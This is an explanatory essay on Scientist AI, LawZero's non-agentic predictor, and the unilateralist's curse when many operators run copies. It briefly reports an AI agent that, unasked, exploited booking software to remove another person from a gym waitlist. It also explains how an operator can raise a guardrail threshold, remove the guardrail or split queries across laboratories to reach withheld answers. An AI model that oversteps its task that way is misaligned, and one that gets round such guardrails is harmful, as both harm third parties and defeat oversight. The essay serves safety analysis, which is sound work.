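# The unilateralist's curse when many operators can use one powerful AI predictor

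## What are a non-agentic predictor and its operators?

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that returns probabilities for statements and whose training does not reward it for bringing about any outcome. Suppose a thousand laboratories each run a copy of the same predictor, and its answers are honest, meaning they depend only on the evidence. Staff at 999 of the laboratories ask about drug candidates and battery materials. Staff at the remaining one want to poison a city's water, so they ask which of several methods would most probably work, and they also get honest probabilities. Every copy has worked as its designers intended, but a catastrophe may still follow, and the other 999 laboratories have no veto over it.

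A predictor's operators are the people or organisations that decide what it is for and control how it runs. How much danger a non-agentic predictor removes depends on its operators as well as its design. The best-developed proposal for such a predictor is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues.

### What makes a system agentic

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) breaks agency into three properties: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the range of actions open to the system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Each comes in degrees, and according to the paper, agency is dangerous only when all three are present. It gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be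 very intelligent but has no affordances.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives more everyday examples. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns from its observations has no such preference. But if its developers count one class double during training, it favours that class for reasons other than the evidence.

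Language models are a less clear case. Fornasiere and colleagues do not count a language model as goal-directed if developers train it only to match the statistics of human text. But developers can easily make it goal-directed by rewarding it for responses that people like, or by putting it inside a scaffold, which is a program that chooses what to ask the model and acts on its answers. Anyone who runs an honest predictor can also make it goal-directed with a scaffold.

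### Scientist AI

The 2025 proposal keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness and cuts affordances to a minimum. It has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the available data, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally it does so by averaging over the theories T:

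P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose a predictor is asked whether a drug will work. Its world model assigns probability 0.7 to a theory of the disease that implies the drug works nine times in ten, and 0.3 to a rival theory that implies it works one time in five. The probability that the drug works is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This is the only right answer given the world model, which leaves no room for choosing an answer because of its effects. A real system would only approximate that number.

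*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps this idea but rearranges the parts. The central component is now called the Predictor. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that help with a hard question, much as a sketch of a proof helps someone judge a conjecture. A scaffold around both includes a guardrail that withholds an answer or blocks an action when the predicted harm is too high. In a typical exchange, described in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05.

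Two features of the training are supposed to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, the dataset records claims as things people said. If a company says its product is safe, the dataset records that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor must estimate whether the product is safe. The Predictor can then learn from people's claims and wishes without imitating them. Second, no training signal depends on what happens in the world after the Predictor gives an answer, so training never favours answers that steer events. The hope is that the Predictor can predict agents without being one, so that it could forecast that a fraudster will lie but have no reason to lie itself. The 2026 paper also argues formally that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, though the argument does not cover deliberate misuse by humans.

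The designers intend the system for three uses. Scientists would use it to generate and test hypotheses, for example in medicine. Companies would use it as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Predictor would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. AI researchers would use it to help design even more capable systems, a task that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

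None of this exists yet as a finished product. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. When Patriquin visited in July 2026 for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero had roughly 40 staff and had not decided what its product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. That same month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, and in September it announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The funding will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

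The technical work is still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper states what converting raw text into attributed claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a programme that tests each component separately, at increasing scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The thousand laboratories are therefore hypothetical for now, and any estimate of what they could do with a powerful Scientist AI has to come from reasoning about the design.

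### How an operator gets an agent out of a predictor

A system that only returns probabilities neither plans nor acts. The operator can supply what is missing, and Bengio and colleagues pointed this out themselves in 2025: someone asks the system what to do to achieve a goal, does it, feeds back the resulting observations and continues from there. Written out for a predictor that accepts only statements, the loop goes like this:

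1. The operator writes the goal as a statement G, say "this greenhouse yields 40 tonnes of tomatoes this season".
2. The operator lists some possible actions. An ordinary language model could draw up the list.
3. For each action a, the operator asks for the probability of G, given the record h of everything that has happened so far and given that the operator does a.
4. The operator carries out the action with the highest probability.
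5. The operator adds the result to the record and goes back to step 2.

In each round, the operator picks the action a that maximises P(G | h, a). Suppose the predictor returns 0.35 for earlier heating, 0.30 for more water and 0.50 for a different variety of tomato. The operator plants the different variety. A month later mildew appears, the operator adds it to the record, and in the next round a fungicide gets the highest probability. If a scaffold automatically lists the actions, queries the predictor and carries out the highest-scoring action, the whole system behaves like an agent with the goal of growing tomatoes.

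The predictor inside the loop still has no preference about the tomatoes. A saboteur who wanted the crop to fail could send the same queries, get the same three numbers, and choose to water the plants more because that action has the lowest number, 0.30. The preferences come entirely from the operator, who chose the goal in step 1 and the rule for picking an action in step 4. Of the three properties of agency, the predictor contributes intelligence, and the loop adds goal-directedness and affordances. The operator doesn't need to retrain the predictor, and its honest predictions help whoever runs the loop.

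Such an agent's capability would depend on the accuracy of the predictor and on the quality of the list in step 2, since the loop can only choose actions that have been proposed. Choosing one step at a time is also short-sighted, although an operator can avoid this by asking about whole plans. The agent might well be slower or clumsier than a system trained to act from the start, but there is little reason to expect it to be weak, and LawZero's own plans rely on something similar. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor then estimates the chance that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new vulnerability. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions of the Predictor among the organisation's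 current research. This intended use differs from the poisoners' use in its goal and guardrail, and an operator may be able to change both.

### Two kinds of risk, and the number of operators

Scientist AI's designers mainly want to remove misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing goals nobody meant it to have. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes misalignment more loosely, as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Lu and Bengio retell a case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the waitlist. The man had not asked it to do this, and the agent could not undo it.

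Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. The poisoners in the opening case are an example, because harm was their goal. The two risks differ in whose goal the harm serves.

Some cases are hard to classify because the predictor has no goal of its own and the operator means no harm. An operator might run the loop with a harmless but carelessly worded goal, and the action most likely to achieve it might hurt someone, much as in the gym example. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people who turn the system into an unguarded agent, perhaps for economic or military purposes, could cause humans to lose control. This kind of harm comes about in a similar way to misalignment, but it begins when an operator decides to build an agent, so it has more chances to occur when there are more operators.

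Operators also differ from users, who only send questions to a predictor that an operator runs. If a hospital runs a copy on its own machines, the hospital is the operator and a doctor typing in questions is a user. A user can also attempt the question-and-act loop, but every query has to pass the operator's guardrail.

In one of LawZero's toy examples, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor computes a 55% chance of success. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, which is far above the allowed threshold, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction". The user cannot see the 55%, but the system has already computed it, and someone who controls the software could read it or raise the threshold until the guardrail lets it through. That person has unguarded access, meaning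 the ability to run the predictor with no guardrail or with one they can change. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse the system and that access to it will need restriction and regulation, but they remain optimistic about a safe public interface. Such an interface would constrain users but not a laboratory with its own copy and full control of the code around it.

The claim to test is that non-agentic design lowers total risk, which includes both misalignment and misuse. LawZero's formal argument supports only a weaker claim, about goals arising inside the Predictor. The stronger claim could still be true if misalignment is by far the larger danger, because removing most of it would then be worth some extra misuse. It could be false if a predictor that seems safe gets many more operators than an agent that seems dangerous, and enough of those operators have unguarded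 access.

Increasing the number of operators who can each act alone, N, raises the risk that someone uses the predictor harmfully, but not the risk that the predictor has hidden goals. All copies of a predictor come from the same training, so if that training produced no hidden goals, no copy has any, however many there are. Operators differ in their aims, competence and judgement, so each additional operator is another chance of harmful use, even if all of them mean well. Under what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, a group of well-meaning agents takes a harmful action too often when any one of them can take it alone, because only one needs to misjudge it as good.

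## What does the predictor's safety case leave to its operators?

LawZero's formal safety case for Scientist AI is about what training puts inside the Predictor. It leaves operators to decide which harms count, how much added risk is tolerable and whether the guardrail stays on.

### Training that ignores consequences

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply the rule that training must ignore an answer's effects to the choice of which saved version of the model to release, as well as to rewards. The rule covers both predicted and observed effects. Suppose developers trained five versions, ran each in a hospital for a month and kept the one whose patients did best. Choosing that version would break the rule because it selects for influence over patients. The developers could still use the hospital's results in later training, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

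The Predictor learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, it may have to estimate how likely a bank is to fail if a certain forecast about the bank becomes public. Training pushes that estimate towards what the evidence supports, whether or not anyone wants the bank to fail.

The rule also has a mathematical version, which relies on symmetry. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, training must treat a Predictor the same way after those futures are swapped. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at every step. The published probability of an upward step affects the step, so a Predictor could steer the number. It could steer to +10 by publishing a high probability of an upward step when the number is below +10 and a low one when it is above. Swapping up and down turns this Predictor into one that steers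 to −10, and symmetric training cannot favour either one. A Predictor that is itself symmetric cannot steer to +10. Symmetry does not rule out steering towards zero, though, because zero is its own mirror image. It is also hard to check from a system's outward behaviour whether its training obeyed the symmetry.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training that ignores consequences could still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. To say how likely this is, Bengio and colleagues first define "dangerous". The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system having reduced people's ability to shut it down. They then compare the chance of H when the Predictor answers with its guardrail in place to the chance of H when it gives no answers.

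A Predictor is dangerous if it raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of H. They rise by about 0.69 whenever the odds double, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 1% to just under 2%. The probabilities are those the training data support, so a hazard that isn't evident in the data doesn't count.

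The theorem itself is one inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes Predictors before training, when their settings are random. If they are sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are, overall, from the honest ones, R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction found in any band. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell, because training always ends in some band and the dangerous share of every band is at most that product. To take invented figures, if at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common there, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million.

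The hard part is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because causing H takes a long series of errors that fit together, and very few Predictors make exactly those errors. They argue that C_bad is small because the training rule does not reward consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation.

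Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can compute either number directly. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they could not prove it by finding none. Dangerous Predictors also might not be rare if training barely penalises the harmful errors.

The case also assumes that nobody has chosen the training data or the starting assumptions to steer honest answers towards harm. It further assumes that a perfectly honest Predictor, with its guardrail in place, keeps the added risk within A_safe. The theorem does not establish the second assumption, which depends on how the operator sets up the guardrail and what questions the Predictor is asked.

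### How non-agentic is the Predictor?

A commenter on the forum post announcing Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper objected that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and non-agents. The paper had called a chess engine goal-directed and an ordinary classifier not. But the commenter wrote that one could easily train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and that it would differ from a chess-playing agent only in how its outputs were labeled. The commenter also expected a powerful enough system to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that a model that learns to predict deceivers might apply what it learned to itself. People might also accidentally turn question-answering systems into agents once the answers regularly lead to action.

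The respondent described the paper's arguments as Bengio's and offered a separate defence, in which agency is a spectrum. A system's place on it depends on how much its training rewards outcomes, over how long a period, and how much of the world lies between its outputs and those outcomes. A system that learns from a company's share price over years of rapid trading and feedback would be at the top. Today's language models, which are rewarded for outcomes over shorter periods, are much lower, and systems whose training depends only on their outputs are at the bottom. The respondent conceded that an agent could emerge by accident even there, but thought it much less likely. The designers' own three properties of agency also come in degrees, so the design does not depend on a sharp line between agents and non-agents.

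Another commenter suggested that if agency is useful, less agentic training may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power could bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

The most useful part of the reply is a test for whether a system is an agent. A powerful agent's outputs are the ones that will bring about its goal given how people will use them, so the outputs have to change if people's plans change. An honest predictor's answers depend on the evidence and stay the same however people plan to use them. The chess classifier is not an agent by this test, because it gives a blunder the same low grade even when the player is trying to lose.

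However, the test applies only to the predictor itself. The same person agreed that a scaffold with a feedback loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long-term reward training does. So both sides agree that an operator can add agency, though they disagree about how often it will appear unintentionally.

### What the guardrail catches, and who sets it

For each question, the guardrail estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H:

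increase = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

The guardrail withholds the prediction if the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches a threshold α. In the toxin example, the chance of harm after release was 30%. Suppose it would be 5% if the system withheld the answer. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds by about 2.1, which makes the odds roughly eight times as high. With α = 0.1, which lets the odds rise by about a tenth, the guardrail withholds the answer.

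This rule works even when the harm comes from someone other than the Predictor. The estimate covers whatever follows from releasing an answer, including what the recipient does, and it can take earlier questions into account. A working guardrail therefore also protects against misuse by users, which Bengio and colleagues give as their reason for not releasing the Predictor's raw answers. Honest prediction is useful here because, although its accuracy would help a poisoner, it also helps the guardrail recognise one.

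But an operator with unguarded access can remove the guardrail, hide the earlier questions from it or raise α. The operator can also leave the guardrail running and define H narrowly. A defence ministry, for example, might count only harm to its own citizens. Bengio and colleagues consider the choice of H a difficult value judgement for humans to make, and they do not try to resolve it. One of their examples of H is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, and an operator who hopes to be that actor has an obvious reason to leave it out.

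Careful operators may also have good reasons to change the settings. The rule treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, but in a hospital, withholding one can lead to a patient's death. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold.

Sometimes the Predictor could honestly give more than one answer. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, because depositors stay calm, and a 90% chance if the published forecast is 90%, because they panic. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold and require it to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as picking the safer forecast. An operator who had bet against the bank could pick the 90% forecast instead, and it would still be honest.

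### What the case excludes

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor from their safety case. The argument also does not cover isolated honest mistakes, so it does not rule out a disaster caused by a single wrong answer.

An operator who can change the Predictor's parameters could also retrain it. Rewarding it for results in the world would break the training rule, and the theorem would then give no assurance about the retrained system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards would bring back the pressure their design is meant to exclude.

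The theorem covers a single Predictor, and its designers leave the interaction of several to future work. This is a serious gap because a poisoner whom one laboratory refuses may get the answer from another, in which case refusing hardly lowers the chance of harm. Suppose that chance is 30% if this laboratory releases the answer and 28% if it doesn't. The increase in log-odds is about 0.097, just under the guardrail's threshold of 0.1, and the guardrail therefore releases the answer. The same calculation applies at every other laboratory, so all of them may release an answer that any of them would have withheld if it had been the only one. This can happen because the published rule changes one answer and holds everything else fixed. Designers could avoid it by comparing release with a refusal by every copy at once.

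The 2025 paper is more explicit about misuse. Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent. They also listed harms that don't require repeatedly asking the system questions and acting on its answers, including bioweapon design, better explosives and propaganda tailored to particular voters. As a technical safeguard, they proposed having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers, and they required any guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

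Bengio and colleagues stressed that technical solutions alone cannot deal with any of these risks, and called for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. Although their paper's main purpose is to offer an alternative to superintelligent agents, they even conceded that humanity might need a safe one to defend itself against a rogue system, which could arise if hostile actors converted a non-agentic AI into an agent.

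### A million acceptable answers

An operator who leaves the guardrail intact still has to keep track of the total risk. The threshold α applies to one answer, while A_safe limits the effect of all the answers together. Bengio and colleagues point out that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total, and they suggest dividing the total among the releases. Suppose an operator expects to release a million answers and sets A_safe at 0.1. If the increases simply add up, an equal division gives each answer:

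α = 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000001

Even with a threshold of 0.00001, a million answers just below it could together raise the log-odds of a harm by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. That would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 69%. This is the worst case, and a real operator would be far from it if most questions were about harmless topics such as tomatoes.

The division assumes additivity, meaning that the total increase in log-odds is no larger than the sum of the increases for each answer on its own. Two answers that are useless separately but complete a recipe together would violate this. The assumption would be safer if the guardrail measured each answer's effect given everything already released, and assumed that no more answers would follow. For a fixed list of answers, the increases would then add up to the total increase from releasing them all. But this requires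 a complete record of past releases, and an operator's record normally covers only its own system, so it would miss some of the answers if a user split their questions between two laboratories.

An approximate Predictor is also unlikely to detect such small changes in probability reliably. If H has a chance of one in 10,000, a log-odds increase of 0.0000001 raises that chance by only about one in a hundred billion. An operator with a million questions to answer will be tempted to loosen the threshold or restart the count every day. Bengio and colleagues mention resets and running totals as options but leave them to future work.

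### All must fail, or one is enough

To show how rare dangerous Predictors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine one that guards a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, whom the chatbot gradually makes more vulnerable. Suppose this takes 100 safety-critical replies per user, and the guardrail has to pass every one of them by mistake. The Predictor must then make 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1 in 100 comparable Predictors makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is:

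0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. Independence is doubtful here because a single blind spot about slow manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors at once, in which case the fraction might be closer to 1 in 100. But however the errors are related, this harm requires all of them, and requiring more errors can lower a harm's probability but cannot raise it.

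Operators, by contrast, can cause harm even when the Predictor answers every question honestly. A poisoner who needs 10,000 answers wants them to be honest, and coordinates them by choosing the questions. The only failure needed is for one operator with unguarded access to decide to do harm, or to mistake a harmful action for a good one.

Using the same figures, suppose 10,000 independent operators each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. The true chance per operator may be far below 1 in 100, but making the Predictor even less likely to have hidden goals would not reduce it.

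## What is the unilateralist's curse, and can well-meaning operators avoid it?

Suppose twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Each country studies the idea separately, and nineteen conclude that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and starts spraying. All twenty governments want what is best for the world, yet the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use a version of this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

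The curse concerns agents who all care about the common good. Each relies on its own estimate of an action's value, and that value is the same no matter who acts. Operators who want to do harm, or don't care whether they do, add a separate risk.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the simple example of ten well-meaning organisations that each judge a tricky proposal correctly 90% of the time. If the proposal is harmful and they judge it independently, the probability that all ten reject it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So at least one goes ahead about 65% of the time, although each organisation alone would make this mistake only 10% of the time.

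### From one agent's error to the group's

Bostrom and colleagues work out how often an agent errs from the value of the action. Let V* be the action's true value to everyone, which is negative if the action is harmful. The agents don't know V*. Each of the N agents forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. An agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one when its error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability:

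p = 1 − F(−V*)

All N agents refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that someone acts is:

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If V* = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with about two thirds of errors between −1 and 1), then p is 15.9%. The chance that someone takes the harmful action is 29% with two agents, 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

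These errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but they don't cancel out, because an agent who is too pessimistic about a harmful action refrains, which doesn't stop an agent who is too optimistic. Having many agents helps when the action is good. If V* = 1, all five agents wrongly refrain only about once in 10,000 cases.

More harmful actions are harder to mistake for good ones, but a large number of agents can make up for this:

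| True value V* | One agent errs (p) | Someone acts, N = 5 | Someone acts, N = 20 | Someone acts, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 74% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% |

The first column is measured in units of a typical error, so V* = −3 means a harm three times as large as a typical error. A single laboratory would mistake such an action for a good one about once in 740 times, but with a thousand laboratories there is a 74% chance that at least one would. A catastrophe can also belong in the top row if the agents' estimates of it are uncertain enough, as they may well be for a new technology.

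The curse is most serious when nobody can undo the action. Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder form remains for reversible actions, because agents waste resources undoing each other's mistakes and may repeatedly do and undo the same action.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each estimates its value separately. The company with the highest estimate wins, but that estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Adding bidders makes this worse. The main difference is that each bidder wants a bargain for itself, while the agents in the unilateralist's curse want what is best for everyone.

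In the example with V* = −1, the average of five estimates is typically close to −1. But the highest of the five averages about +0.16, which is enough to make the action look worthwhile. With twenty agents, the highest estimate averages about +0.87.

Large groups can also be very accurate. The first result surveyed in *Jury theorems*, which the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785, applies when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority is then more reliable than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as, in a sense, the reverse of this theorem. The same twenty people who could decide very well by voting could decide very badly if any of them can act alone.

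Their clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have imported some. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought in a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Rabbits became the country's most reviled pest and destroyed large areas of farmland. The example is imperfect because Austin also wanted something to hunt, but it shows how little a unilateral action may require of the person who takes it.

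Secrets are especially prone to the curse because anyone who knows one can reveal it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether the staff were wrong. An operator could face a similar choice after using a predictor to discover something dangerous but useful.

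### When any one agent can block an action

The curse also works in reverse. If an action needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic agent decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what is best for the world.

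The same mathematics applies to vetoes, with the sign changed. If a good action has V* = 1 and five agents can each veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. Giving every operator a veto over the others would therefore replace the unilateralist's curse with the opposite problem, in which good actions are blocked too often. That could still be worthwhile for actions that might be catastrophic, where wrongly going ahead does far more harm than wrongly holding back, but it would not be for most medical research.

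### How agents could lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and discuss several ways to follow it. The principle says that an agent who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, just enough that the group can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. The same applies to an agent who could block an action alone.

Agents could share what they know. If five agents average their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, their errors partly cancel, and the chance of taking the harmful action with V* = −1 falls from 58% to 1.3%. But agents may not know who the others are, and consultation takes time. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Scientists who have accidentally made a virus airborne can't ask every other laboratory whether to publish the method without revealing at least part of it. People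 may also still disagree after a full discussion. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational agents cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge, but real people seldom meet these conditions.

Agents who can't communicate could each demand stronger evidence before acting. A sensible bidder for an oil field values it as if everyone else's estimate were lower, and so bids less. Similarly, an agent can value an action as if its own estimate were the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. Each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four.

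For the harmful action with V* = −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four agents acts from 50% to 9%. But the group also misses more good actions. If V* = 1, all four agents refrain 6% of the time, compared with 0.06% without the threshold. To set the threshold, agents also need a rough idea of how many others could act.

The remaining remedies let agents keep their own opinions but not act on them alone. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, because it leaves only one chance of error instead of one per agent. Deferring to an existing law or institution is more realistic. Agents can also create a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.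 The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines. National laws are less useful when an action affects the whole world, because the most permissive country can still allow it.

A majority vote does better than a single decision-maker, since at least three of five agents must make the same mistake. In the example with V* = −1, this has a probability of 3.1%. The table compares the methods for five agents with standard normal errors:

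| Who decides | Harmful action (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V* = 1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one agent can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| One chosen agent | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average of all estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Agents who can't hold a vote could instead imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve. This works less well if people overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains those who know they are unusually optimistic.

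A vote also requires deciding who can take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. Under that rule, a laboratory that declined to run a powerful predictor because it feared the consequences would have no say in how others used theirs. But an operator who intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, because it isn't giving up any of its freedom as the other voters are.

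### Reasoning as if nobody else will act

Bostrom and colleagues derive the curse for naive agents, who act whenever their own estimate is favourable. They doubt that people can do the reasoning needed to correct for this. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, examines what would happen if they could. It accepts the original result but argues that people often forget it applies only to naive agents.

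The post uses a simpler model. An action is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each agent privately receives a signal, "good" or "bad", that is correct with probability s. Everyone wants the action taken if its probability of being good is above a threshold t. A high t means a harmful action would be much worse than a missed opportunity.

Suppose s = 0.75, t = 0.5 and there are three agents, all of whom plan to act if they see a good signal. One of them sees a good signal and thinks it through. If someone else acts, its own choice makes no difference. Its choice matters only if both of the others hold back, and under the plan they hold back only if they saw bad signals. Two bad signals outweigh one good one, and the probability that the action is good is only 25%. The agent should therefore hold back too. In general, this probability is:

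1 / (1 + (s / (1 − s))^(N − 2))

With 15 agents, it is about one in 1.6 million. It is therefore not an equilibrium for every agent to follow its own signal, since at least one could do better by changing only its own strategy.

But if every agent reasons this way and always holds back, their inaction reveals nothing about their signals. An agent with a good signal then has no reason to distrust it and should act, which undermines the plan to hold back. The way out is for agents with good signals to act only some of the time. Let r be the probability that an agent acts after a good signal, with agents who see a bad signal always holding back. In equilibrium:

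r = (k − 1) / (s × k − (1 − s)), where k = (s(1 − t) / ((1 − s)t))^(1 / (N − 1))

If the formula gives a number below 0, r is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, r is 1. With s = 0.75, t = 0.5 and 15 agents, k is about 1.08 and r is about 15%. When the action is bad, each agent has a 25% chance of getting a misleading good signal and, if it does, a 15% chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one of the 15 acts is then 43%, compared with 99% if they all followed their signals.

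As N grows, r falls almost exactly fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra agents, so the chance that someone takes a bad action tends to 42% rather than 100%. In the same limit, the agents miss a good action 19% of the time.

This is an improvement, but the result is still poor. Averaged over good and bad actions, 15 perfectly rational agents are wrong about 30% of the time, while one agent deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. If the 15 took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The post recommends voting as a much faster way to reduce mistakes.

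Rational agents can do worse than a single decision-maker because they all follow the same strategy and can't assign the decision to one of them. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best strategy identical agents can share without communicating is an equilibrium, so no agent can do better by abandoning it alone. Armstrong also notes that agents might do better if they could take different roles. Operators who can't talk to each other when a decision comes up could still benefit from agreeing in advance which of them decides.

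### Can better reasoning remove the error?

The 42% figure depends on how much a single agent can learn. The argument behind it comes from research on juries, especially *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). When conviction needs a unanimous vote, a single juror can acquit, just as a single operator can act. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that their vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, and so vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a larger jury may therefore be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

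Their jurors can receive only two signals, for guilt or innocence, so nobody is ever nearly certain. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, allowed evidence of any strength. Jurors can then usually vote according to whether the evidence passes a cutoff, without randomising, much as in Bostrom and colleagues' threshold remedy. Under a unanimity rule, the chance of a mistake still doesn't fall to zero as the jury grows if no juror can become arbitrarily sure of guilt or innocence. Meirowitz (2002), in *Informative voting and condorcet jury theorems with a continuum of types*, found that mistakes do disappear in very large groups if some signals are perfectly or almost perfectly informative. Martinelli (2002), in *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, showed that the condition for this is equivalent to one already known from auctions, so the link with the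 winner's curse is mathematical.

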